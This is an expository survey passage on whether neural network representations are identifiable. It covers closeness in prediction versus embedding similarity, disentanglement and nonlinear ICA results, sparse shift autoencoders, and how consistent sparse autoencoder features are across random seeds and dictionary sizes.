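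Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues proved a formal version of this in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025). They construct pairs of models in which the embeddings for each label form a cluster pointing towards that label's unembedding, with the clusters arranged in a different order in each model. As the unembeddings grow longer, both models become nearly certain of the same labels, so the KL divergence between them tends to zero, but their embeddings stay fixed and far from linearly related. In a simulation, lengthening the unembeddings from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001. The standard training loss equals the KL divergence from the data up to a constant, so two models can both be close to optimal and still have dissimilar embeddings.

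The researchers saw something similar in networks they trained to classify photographs with two-dimensional embeddings. In one network the cluster for trucks lay between those for automobiles and ships, and in another between those for automobiles and horses. The two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 and a mean canonical correlation of 0.55. Equally good models can therefore have dissimilar embeddings, but the KL divergence between these two was about 1.1, which is not small, so they are not a natural example of the theorem.

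Nielsen and colleagues propose replacing KL divergence with a log-likelihood variance distance. It compares how log-probabilities vary in the two models, after rescaling, and takes the worst case over a chosen set of inputs and labels, so unlikely tokens count as much as likely ones. If this distance is at most ε, a corresponding measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2dε, where d is the dimension of the representations. The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2d), which is about 0.00065 for 768 dimensions. The distances between the trained photograph classifiers were too large for the bound to apply, even with two dimensions.

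Models with closer predictions may still tend to have more similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of 16 to 256 units to classify points in a plane, using twenty random seeds for each width and keeping only networks with accuracy above 90 per cent. Wider networks had closer predictions under the new distance and more similar representations, and both measures varied less between seeds. This agrees with the effect of width that Roeder and colleagues saw, although the task is tiny compared with language modelling.

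*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure called logit distance, the root-mean-square difference between the two models' scores after centring them to average zero in each context. A small enough logit distance guarantees a high mean canonical correlation. KL divergence can also give a guarantee if no token's probability falls below some τ, since the squared logit distance is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. But with 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million, and even a divergence of one millionth would allow a squared distance of 23.

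The choice of measure matters in distillation, where engineers train a student model to imitate a teacher. In one experiment, the teacher classified images of birds into 33 classes, and a linear probe on its embeddings identified attributes such as crest colour with 92 per cent accuracy. Students that minimised KL divergence reached 93 per cent accuracy on the classes, slightly above the teacher's 91, but probes on their embeddings reached only 6 per cent on the attributes, where guessing would score about 3. Students that minimised the squared logit distance reached 92 per cent on the classes and 72 per cent on the attributes. The researchers have not yet tried this with language models, and they warn that matching every logit could teach a student the noise in the teacher's scores for unlikely labels.

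### Similarity measures and their invariances

If two models make the same predictions, have the same number of dimensions and satisfy the diversity condition, their embeddings share the properties that every invertible linear map M preserves. They may differ in other properties. The examples below use M = diag(3, 1) again.

| Property of the embeddings | Invariant? | Reason or example |
|---|---|---|
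| Whether a flat boundary separates two groups of contexts | Yes | The boundary w·f(x) = b becomes ((M⁻¹)ᵀw)·(Mf(x)) = b |
| Whether two differences are parallel | Yes | M keeps parallel vectors parallel |
| Whether one embedding is the midpoint of two others | Yes | M preserves averages |
| Length | No | (1, 1) grows from √2 to √10 |
| Angle and cosine | No | The cosine between (1, 1) and (1, −1) rises from 0 to 0.8 |
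| Nearest neighbour | No | (1, 1) starts out closer to (2.5, 1) than to (1, −1), and ends up closer to the transformed (1, −1) |
| Directions of greatest variance | No | A stretched coordinate can come to dominate |

Without diversity, the invariant properties are guaranteed only for the parts of the embeddings that affect predictions. Even with diversity, the table covers only whether a separating boundary exists, not how easily a probe finds one. M changes the gap between the two groups being separated, so a probe trained on few examples, or with a penalty on large weights, may perform differently on equivalent models.

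Measures of similarity between networks differ in which of these changes they ignore. CCA is unaffected by any invertible linear map, so it gives equivalent models a perfect score. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is unaffected only by rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. For the four embeddings (±1, ±1), the linear version of CKA between the originals and their images under diag(3, 1) is 10/√164, or about 0.78, even though the two models make identical predictions. With 768 uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, stretching one of them far enough lowers CKA to about 1/√768, or 0.04.

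A low CKA score between last layers is therefore no evidence that two models make different predictions or encode different concepts linearly. CKA is still useful to researchers who care about further training by gradient descent, because its narrower invariance makes it sensitive to relative scales, which affect that training. Nielsen and colleagues present their measures as suited to questions of identifiability and do not claim that they are right in general.

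Two models can have perfect CCA scores and still make different predictions. If one model has the same embeddings as another but unembeddings twice as long, CCA gives 1 for both, yet the model with longer unembeddings makes more confident predictions. For the models to be equivalent, if M maps one model's embeddings to the other's, (M⁻¹)ᵀ must map the unembeddings. CCA doesn't test this because it compares the embeddings and unembeddings separately. A common variant first reduces each set of embeddings to its directions of greatest variance. This removes noise, but it also makes the score depend on scale again, because an invertible linear map can change which directions those are.

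### Only the last layer

All these theorems concern the last layer, where the model takes a dot product of f(x) and g(y) and converts the scores into probabilities. The proofs rely on that form, which does not hold for earlier layers because their activations pass through further nonlinear steps. One network might represent a quantity z in a middle layer while another represents z³ and takes the cube root later. Their predictions and final embeddings could be identical, but no linear map would relate their middle layers. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem. Some of the evidence for linear structure comes from those layers, including earlier findings of relational linearity that Marconato and colleagues cite. The all-or-none theorem therefore does not show that equivalent models must share the linear structure found there.

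Even in the last layer, an unknown M can mix all the coordinates, so no single coordinate is identifiable from the predictions. Recovering individual latent variables requires further assumptions.

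## Latent factors that data alone do not single out

Mixed coordinates also became a problem when researchers tried to train networks to recover the separate factors behind a set of unlabelled images. Suppose a program draws coloured shapes, choosing the shape, colour and position of each independently. These choices are latent variables, unobserved quantities that generate the data. A network trained only on the pictures has a disentangled representation if changing one factor, such as colour, changes only one coordinate of the representation.

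### Rotating two Gaussian variables

Let z₁ and z₂ be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, where z₁ sets the position of a dot and z₂ its brightness. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The joint density of z₁ and z₂ depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the origin, and rotation preserves distance. The rotated variables u₁ and u₂ are therefore also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. A second model can start from u₁ and u₂, rotate them back, and draw the dot exactly as the first model does. Both models produce the same distribution of pictures, so no amount of data can determine which pair of variables is the real one, even though u₁ mixes position and brightness. Every other angle of rotation gives another model in the same equivalence class.

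The axes can be recovered if the data are a linear mixture of latent variables that are not Gaussian. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are spread uniformly between −1 and 1, so their possible values fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, with new variables u₁ and u₂. When u₁ is 0, u₂ can lie anywhere between −√2 and √2, but when u₁ is close to √2, u₂ must be close to 0. The rotated variables are therefore not independent, even though they are uncorrelated, so the assumption of independence rules them out. Independent component analysis (ICA) relies on this assumption to separate mixed signals, such as two voices picked up by two microphones. Comon proved in 1994 that linearly mixed independent sources are identifiable up to order and scale if at most one of them is Gaussian.

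### Why nonlinear mixing brings the problem back

The pixels of a picture are not a linear function of an object's position, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence is no longer enough to single out the original variables once the mixing can be nonlinear. We can easily build a rival set from two independent variables that are uniform between 0 and 1. We stretch each one into a Gaussian, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and squeeze each result back into a uniform variable. The new variables are also uniform and independent. The point (0.50, 0.50) stays where it is, but (0.84, 0.50) moves to about (0.76, 0.24), so changing only the first original variable changes both new ones.

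Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) used this construction to prove an impossibility theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any two or more independent latent variables with a density, there are infinitely many invertible transformations that preserve their joint distribution and make every new variable depend on every old one. A network's representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to the original variables is therefore entangled with respect to the transformed ones, and the pictures alone do not determine which set generated them.

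The theorem covers arbitrary generative models, which leaves open that real images have some structure a well-chosen method could exploit. The method would then need a bias towards certain solutions, and that bias would have to match the data. Locatello and colleagues therefore tested whether six existing methods had such a bias. All six were versions of the variational autoencoder, in which an encoder reduces an image to a few latent numbers (ten in this study) and a decoder reconstructs the image from them. Each version adds its own pressure towards separate factors. They trained every method at six strengths of that pressure, with 50 random seeds each, on seven sets of simple images, for a total of more than 12,000 models.

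They scored the models with six measures of disentanglement. For one of these, they held a single factor fixed in a batch of images, let the others vary, and tested whether a classifier could identify the fixed factor from the representation. On average, the choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variance in scores. Method and strength together explained 59 per cent, and the remaining 41 per cent came from the random seed. Because of the seed, models with bad settings often scored higher than models with good ones.

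The researchers also found no way to pick out the good models without labels. Reconstruction error and similar quantities were little help. Settings chosen by their score on one data set and one measure did at least as well as a random model in 80.7 per cent of trials with a new seed. That rate fell to 54.9 per cent when the data set and the measure also changed.

These results fit the theorem, but they don't measure the ambiguity it describes, because models trained with different seeds can also differ in how well they fit the data. The scores are also imperfect. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that the measures don't always agree on what counts as disentangled.

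### An observed variable that breaks the tie

One remedy is to observe something else about each data point, such as a class label or the time of recording. Suppose the two Gaussian variables each have variance 1 in the morning, but the variance of z₁ rises to 4 in the afternoon. The morning data are consistent with any rotation. In the afternoon, however, the 45-degree variables u₁ and u₂ have a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so they are not independent. If we assume that the latent variables are independent at each time of day, only the original axes remain possible, up to order and scale.

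Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved that under certain conditions, latent variables can be recovered from nonlinear mixtures if an additional variable is observed alongside the data. The latent variables must be independent given this additional variable, and no two settings of them may produce the same noise-free data. If there are n latent variables, and k parameters of each one's distribution can change, the additional variable must take at least nk + 1 values at which the parameters differ in sufficiently varied ways. For two Gaussians whose means and variances both change, that is five values. Under some further smoothness conditions, each recovered variable is a function of exactly one original variable. The order and scale of the original variables remain unknown, and this function may be nonlinear.

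Whether a change rules out the rotation depends on the kind of change. Suppose that in the afternoon the mean of z₁ rises from 0 to 3 while both variances stay at 1. The rotated variables then have means of about 2.1 and −2.1, and they are still independent Gaussians with variance 1. Khemakhem and colleagues proved that if only the means of Gaussian variables change, the investigator cannot rule out the rotation by observing at more times of day.

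Khemakhem and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with five latent variables and 40 time segments, designed to satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The method scored above 0.95 on the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), and three standard autoencoders did much worse. The MCC is the average absolute correlation between recovered and true variables, paired one-to-one so that the correlations are as strong as possible. Khemakhem and colleagues had also claimed that the theorem covers discrete observations, such as the tokens that make up text, but they withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof.

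### Interventions

The factors behind real data often influence each other. The height of the sun affects the length of a shadow, for example, so a method that assumes the factors are independent would look for the wrong variables. Causal representation learning is the attempt to recover latent variables together with the causal relations among them. It typically requires data collected under several different interventions on those variables, as Joshi and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper on causality and interpretability.

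The example of the two Gaussians shows why interventions help. Suppose someone fixes z₁ at 0 and lets z₂ vary as before. The rotated variables u₁ and u₂ then both equal z₂/√2, so in the rotated description the intervention changed both variables and made them equal. An investigator who knows that the intervention affected only one latent variable can reject this description without knowing which variable it was. Data from several environments, such as photographs from different hospitals, can also help rule out such descriptions if the investigator has reason to assume that only a few latent variables behave differently between environments.

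An investigator can change any activation in a language model, but that isn't the same as intervening on a latent variable. To change only the sentiment of a text by editing activations, the investigator must already know which direction represents sentiment. Rewriting the text avoids this problem, but a rewrite that makes a review more positive may also change its length, formality or subject.

### Sparse changes between paired texts

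It may be easier to find pairs of texts that differ in several unknown ways but not in every way. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pretty pink frame and an ugly grey one, both round. The paper assumes that the model's embedding z is a linear function of the concepts behind the text, z = Ac. The difference between two embeddings is then A times the change in the concepts, and any concept that stays the same drops out. The model can therefore encode more concepts than it has dimensions, as long as the concepts that vary between paired texts have linearly independent directions and so do not outnumber the dimensions.

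A sparse shift autoencoder learns to reconstruct these differences from a short list of changes. Reconstruction alone would identify the changes only up to an invertible linear map, as with the embeddings in the previous section. Joshi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, also requiring the autoencoder to use few changes per pair leaves only the order and scale of the concepts undetermined.

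Suppose that only language and gender vary. A third of the pairs change language by some amount a, a third change gender by some amount b, and a third change both. As (language, gender) vectors, these changes are (a, 0), (0, b) and (a, b), which have an average of 4/3 nonzero entries per pair. A 45-degree rotation turns (a, 0) into (a/√2, −a/√2), which has two nonzero entries, and also gives (0, b) two. The third kind of pair still has two unless a and b are equal in size. The average rises to 2, so a limit of 4/3 excludes the rotation.

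Now suppose the two concepts are sentiment and topic, and that they change together in every pair of texts. Each change has the form (a, b), with two nonzero entries. Any invertible mixture of sentiment and topic also produces at most two nonzero entries, so the limit on nonzero entries excludes none of these mixtures. If sentiment and topic also change in fixed proportion, a single coordinate can represent both changes. More pairs of the same kind would not help. The investigator needs some pairs in which only sentiment changes and others in which only topic changes.

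For larger sets of concepts, the theorem requires that, for any given concept, every other concept changes in at least one of the pairs that leave the given one unchanged. With three concepts, this holds even if every pair changes exactly two of them, as long as all three combinations occur. Concepts can still be strongly correlated if there are exceptions in both directions.

The sizes of the changes must vary continuously too. If every change has size 1, the three kinds of pair above become (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which average 4/3 nonzero entries. Replacing the second coordinate with gender minus language gives (1, −1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). These also average 4/3, so the wrong description is exactly as sparse as the right one.

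### Do the conditions hold in a language model?

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on the last-layer embeddings of two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. One test used word pairs that differed in language, either English and French or English and German. On Gemma, the MCC between the learned coordinates and the labels was 0.90, compared with 0.58 for GemmaScope, a published sparse autoencoder trained on single activations. On Pythia, the method scored 0.71 and a comparable published autoencoder scored 0.70. For prompts about refusal on Gemma, the method scored 0.62 and GemmaScope scored 0.61, while a linear probe trained with labels reached 0.90. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) on Pythia, the method scored 0.43, below the published autoencoder's 0.49.

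Only one concept varies in several of these tests, so they cannot show whether the method separates concepts. In the artificial word lists where two concepts vary, the changes are binary contrasts such as masculine to feminine. If each contrast shifts the underlying concept by a fixed amount, these lists violate the requirement of continuous variation. The paper's appendix gives a finite set of values as an example that fails this requirement. The method may still succeed on these lists, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Including both pairs that change the two concepts in the same direction and pairs that change them in opposite directions would resolve the ambiguity in the example above. But a high score on such data would not test the theorem under its own assumptions.

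The theorem also assumes that the autoencoder has exactly as many coordinates as there are varying concepts, and that the limit on changes equals the true average number of changes. Nobody knows either figure for ordinary text. When Joshi and colleagues gave the autoencoder the right number of coordinates on their word lists, the MCC was about 0.99, but with extra coordinates it fell to between 0.70 and 0.76. In training, they limited the total size of the changes rather than their number, because a count is hard to optimise.

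Other work uses different kinds of structure. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) uses the order of the text, modelling how concepts affect both later concepts and others at the same moment. Its method has an identifiability guarantee and recovered the known latent structure of synthetic data, including data as large as a real model's activations. It also found interpretable patterns in real activations, but this is weaker evidence because there was no known structure to compare them with. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) claims the first identifiability guarantee for individual concepts in a class of models that arrange concepts in levels. It describes several earlier papers' results on language models as identifying linear subspaces. In the Gaussian example, that would be like finding the plane that contains position and brightness without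 finding the two axes.

All these guarantees require a true list of latent variables to recover. For the coloured shapes, the program that drew them supplies this list. Text has no true concept labels, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper, and they propose asking instead what a representation lets an investigator do. By computing the MCC between two training runs with different random seeds, one can still test whether they arrive at the same coordinates. Agreement would be evidence that the method has a unique solution, but two concepts that always change in fixed proportion would pass this test as a single coordinate.

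## Sparse autoencoder features from different random seeds

Researchers have compared training runs with different random seeds most thoroughly for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation of a larger model as a sum of a few directions from a long list called a dictionary. Interpretability researchers adopted it because individual units in language models often respond to several unrelated concepts. Their working assumption is that a model represents many more concepts than it has units, each as its own direction, with only a few active at a time.

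Let x be an activation. The autoencoder first computes a code f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), a long list of non-negative numbers that are mostly zero. It then rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = f₁(x)a₁ + f₂(x)a₂ + … + b

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the dictionary directions and b is a constant. Researchers call each entry of the code, together with its weights and its direction, a latent. Training minimises

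‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x))

where the first term is the reconstruction error, S penalises codes that are not sparse, and λ sets the balance between them. In the standard version, σ is a ReLU and S is the sum of the entries of the code. Halving every entry and doubling every direction would lower this penalty without changing x̂, so engineers fix the length of each direction at 1. TopK autoencoders need no penalty, because they keep only the k largest entries and set the rest to zero.

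### When a sparse dictionary is unique

A dictionary usually has more directions than the activation has coordinates, so several codes, or lists of coefficients on the directions, can produce the same activation. For example, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, the activation (1, 1) is both the sum of the first two and √2 times the third. If a code may use only one direction, only the second of these is allowed. A dictionary satisfies the spark condition at sparsity k if no two different codes with at most k nonzero entries produce the same activation.

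Two different dictionaries might fit the same data equally well. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts an earlier theorem that rules this out under strong assumptions. Suppose two dictionaries of the same size satisfy the spark condition, and both reproduce a set of activations exactly, using at most k directions for each activation. If the set covers enough combinations of directions, the two dictionaries are identical up to order and scale. For a dictionary of D directions, the theorem guarantees that a suitable set of k × C(D, k)² activations exists, where C(D, k) is the number of ways to choose k directions from D.

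That is 940,800 activations for D = 16 and k = 3. For D = 16,384 and k = 64, which are ordinary settings for a small language model, the number has more than 360 digits. Fewer may be enough in practice. Song and colleagues ran a simulation with 16 true directions in eight dimensions, using 50,000 samples. A TopK autoencoder learned directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for a standard autoencoder.

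They argue that TopK training encourages the theorem's conditions to hold. If the encoder always recovers a code from the activation that the code decodes to, then two different codes can't decode to the same activation, so the spark condition holds. But autoencoders trained on language models don't reproduce activations exactly, and the loss has many local optima. Two training runs can therefore end with different dictionaries even if the best dictionary is unique.

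### Changing only the seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their initial weights. Both autoencoders in the first pair had 32,768 latents and were trained on activations from the sixth feedforward layer of the language model Pythia 160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order.

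Latents have no natural order, so comparing two runs requires matching their latents. Suppose latent A₁ in one run has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with B₁ in the other and 0.8 with B₂, while A₂ has a similarity of 0.85 with B₁ and 0.1 with B₂. Pairing each latent with its nearest neighbour would use B₁ twice. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, here A₁ with B₂ and A₂ with B₁. They applied it once to the encoder weights, which determine when a latent is active, and once to the decoder directions, which determine what it adds to the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

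By this rule, the two Pythia runs shared 42 per cent of their latents. Autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. The researchers also trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia and found that, on average, about 35 per cent of a run's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs.

Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could predict its activations fairly accurately. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and was active on characters embedded in longer words. A single run therefore misses features that a researcher would find meaningful.

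Features from standard autoencoders were more consistent across seeds than those from TopK autoencoders, even at the same sparsity, which may explain why earlier work was more optimistic. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust across two seeds, although changing the seed also changed the sample of text. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way of dividing up activation space rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

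### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, enough to measure the stability of individual features. Each autoencoder had 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active at a time. All were trained on the same billion tokens in the same order. A feature counts as reappearing in another run if any decoder direction there has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. Its reappearance rate is the fraction of the 95 other runs in which it reappears.

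The mean rate was about 0.75, but few features were close to it. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The researchers call a feature stable if its rate is at least 95 per cent and unstable if its rate is at most 5 per cent. In their comparisons for this layer and dictionary size, 45 to 52 per cent of features were stable and 8 to 10 per cent were unstable. With longer training, the unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent after ten billion tokens.

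Unstable features tended to respond to spelling. A typical one was described as "the substring 'Tro' at the start of words", whereas stable features included one for reflexive pronouns and one for the phrase "no longer". Among features with reasonably accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of descriptions for unstable features and 11.3 per cent for stable ones. Given only the descriptions and some labelled examples, GPT-5 sorted 100 new features into the two groups with 88 per cent accuracy.

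The researchers then tested how much each group contributes by masking chosen latents, or setting them to zero, before rebuilding the activation. They masked stable and unstable features separately, and masked four times as many unstable ones because those are active less often. Masking the unstable features barely changed reconstruction quality, while masking the stable ones reduced it substantially. The same difference appeared in GPT-2's next-token prediction error when the rebuilt activation replaced the original inside the model.

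### The same plane with different axes

Two runs can have no feature directions in common and still recover the same space. For example, when activations are spread evenly in all directions in a plane, one run might learn the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) and another (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). The activation (1, 2) then has the code (1, 2) in the first run and (2, 1) in the second. Both codes reproduce it exactly with two latents that sum to 3, so the reconstruction error and sparsity penalty are the same for either pair of axes. If each run also has latents for the opposite directions, the error and penalty are also equal on average over the whole plane. As with the rotated Gaussian variables in the previous section, only the plane is identifiable, not its axes.

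These axes would still count as matches, because their cosine similarity is 0.8. In more dimensions the mismatch can be greater. In four dimensions, the directions (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, ½, −½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½) form a complete set of perpendicular axes. Each has a cosine similarity of ½ or −½ with every original axis, so no feature counts as a match under the 0.7 rule.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in the unstable features of GPT-2. They took the leading directions of the space that one run's unstable features span. These directions captured almost as much of the variance in a second run's unstable features as the second run's own leading directions did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one run also worked about equally well on another.

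However, the reproducible subspace is large. The researchers measured its size by effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of directions is spread across. For unstable features, the effective rank was about 450 to 500, or 59 to 65 per cent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable features in samples of the same size. Even a random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture 59 per cent of a vector's squared length on average, so some overlap between runs is unsurprising. Knowing a subspace this large also narrows down the individual features much less than knowing a plane would.

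Gerasimov and colleagues used a simulation to test whether features crowded into a small subspace would become unstable. They built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 confined to one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Features in the crowded plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed on the plane itself far more than they would by chance.

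The researchers recovered some of those 20 features by selecting activations that contained exactly one unstable latent, subtracting the contributions of the other latents, and clustering the results. The cluster centres were closer to the true features than the autoencoder's own directions were. This method is impractical because it requires knowing the number of features in advance, but it shows that the activations contained information about individual features that the autoencoder failed to extract. Disagreement between seeds therefore doesn't prove that the data leave a feature undetermined. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model comes from a choice of axes within a shared subspace.

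### Comparing 30 per cent with 75 per cent

A mean reappearance rate of 0.75 implies that, on average, 75 per cent of one run's features have a match in another run. The 30 per cent on Llama is the same kind of quantity, but the two measurements differ in almost every other way.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
| Source of activations | A feedforward layer's output | The residual stream, the running total to which layers add their outputs |
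| Number of latents | About 131,000 | 16,384 |
| Matching | One-to-one | Nearest neighbour |
| Similarity of at least 0.7 required in | Encoder and decoder, with the same partner | Decoder only |
| Result | 30 per cent shared | 75 per cent reappear on average |

One-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching gave nearly the same results when each team tried both, so the choice between them explains little of the gap between 30 and 75 per cent. Requiring the encoder weights to match as well can only lower the measured overlap, but neither team's headline comparison shows by how much. Dictionary size is another possible cause, since overlap fell in Paulo and Belrose's experiments as they added latents, but Gerasimov and colleagues found no single trend. When they enlarged the dictionary fourfold, the unstable share fell from 21.9 to 8.8 per cent at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6.2 to 46.8 per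 cent at layer 7 of Pythia 160M. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the matching rules.

Studies disagree about which autoencoder architecture learns more stable features across seeds. At similar sparsity on GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81 per cent of a standard autoencoder's features were stable, compared with 52 per cent for TopK, although the standard autoencoder explained less of the variance in the activations (83 per cent against 89). Paulo and Belrose also found standard autoencoders more stable than TopK. In contrast, Song and colleagues found that TopK autoencoders were among the most consistent on Pythia 160M, and they attribute reports of 30 per cent overlap to the use of standard autoencoders.

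Song and colleagues matched features one to one and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs, ignoring sign. TopK scored 0.80. An average of 0.80 could arise if 60 per cent of features matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.5, so it doesn't mean that 80 per cent of features match. Song and colleagues also chose each architecture's settings to maximise this score, and their standard autoencoder had many rarely active latents that lowered its average. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and found that differences in design, objectives and experimental settings make it harder to draw general conclusions about sparse autoencoders.

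### Dictionary size and compound features

Researchers choose the number of latents before training, and different choices produce different features even with the same seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues compared eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. They inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Some latents, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure", reduced the error because they captured information the smaller dictionary had missed. Others increased the error because they duplicated existing latents, and the researchers could swap these in only after removing the latents they resembled.

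A larger dictionary can replace simple features with compound ones, as well as add missing features and divide broad ones into narrower ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can describe a blue square with two active latents, one for blue and one for square. A dictionary of nine can have a separate latent for every combination, so a blue square needs only one. Both descriptions can be exact, but the second is sparser, so the sparsity penalty favours the compound features.

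Leask and colleagues looked for compound latents by training a second autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It broke down the latent for Albert Einstein into latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with E. Given descriptions of a latent's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The breakdown is only partial, since the second autoencoder explained about 55 per cent of the variance in the directions.

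Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete set of indivisible features, and advise choosing the size that suits the task. In the example of colours and shapes, all runs with nine latents could agree perfectly even if the network handled colour and shape separately.

### Making dictionaries more consistent

Restricting which dictionaries are allowed can reduce disagreement. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found that TopK autoencoders trained on DINOv2, an image model, had an average matched similarity of only about 0.5 across seeds. Their archetypal autoencoders require every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. If no activation has a negative coordinate, for example, no dictionary direction can have one either, which would exclude three of the four alternative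 directions in the four-dimensional example above. The constraint made dictionaries much more stable, and a slightly looser version reconstructed activations as well as ordinary autoencoders. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstructions from archetypal autoencoders on text.

Another approach gives the latents an order. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, the method in *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) requires progressively longer portions of the list of latents, each starting from the first latent, to reconstruct the activation. Two latents are then no longer interchangeable, because the earlier one has to be useful without the later one. But ordering can't determine the axes in the evenly spread plane, because any direction would work equally well as the first axis.

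A third approach uses the disagreement between runs to select features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly trained a new autoencoder starting from them. With enough runs, the new autoencoder had few unstable features and explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. It scored slightly better on two of four standard benchmarks and slightly worse on the other two. Some of the selected features became less stable during the final training, which suggests that unstable directions still help with reconstruction. The gain in stability comes partly from selection, because the researchers chose features that reappeared across runs.

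Song and colleagues want researchers to report consistency routinely, because unstable features make it hard to replicate a finding or reuse a label. In their TopK autoencoders, the rarest features had an average similarity of 0.51 across runs, while the most frequent had 0.96. A single score for a whole dictionary can therefore mislead readers about a rare concept.

Their simulations also show that two runs can have a low score even when both learn features close to the true ones. With 160 latents available for 80 true features, the learned directions matched the true ones with an average similarity of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. Each true feature had several good approximations, and different runs learned different ones.

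### Does agreement show that the model uses a feature?

Agreement across seeds shows that a method gives a repeatable answer for one model, one set of texts and one dictionary size. That answer could still reflect the texts more than anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model described when each latent was active, then used the description to judge which tokens had activated it. In many settings, scores for these judgments were similar for random and trained models, especially among larger models. Scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers replaced each token's usual embedding with fresh random noise.

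A random network can preserve patterns that already exist in its input. If a rare word always enters as the same vector, a latent can respond to that word even if the network has learned nothing. In random models, latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas in trained models they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues claim that high average description scores are not enough to show that autoencoders find something of interest in trained models. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest there.

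Stability across seeds distinguishes trained from untrained networks better than accurate latent descriptions do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that recurred across seeds fell sharply at a wide range of similarity thresholds, even though many latents still had accurate descriptions. The reproducible features in the trained GPT-2 therefore depend on training and do not just reflect patterns in the text that any network with that architecture would pass on.

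A feature that depends on training may still have no effect on the model's predictions. The word-count coordinate in the earlier embedding example doesn't affect predictions, but it contributes to the activation, so representing it helps an autoencoder reconstruct activations whatever the seed. The same word-count feature could therefore appear in all 96 runs.

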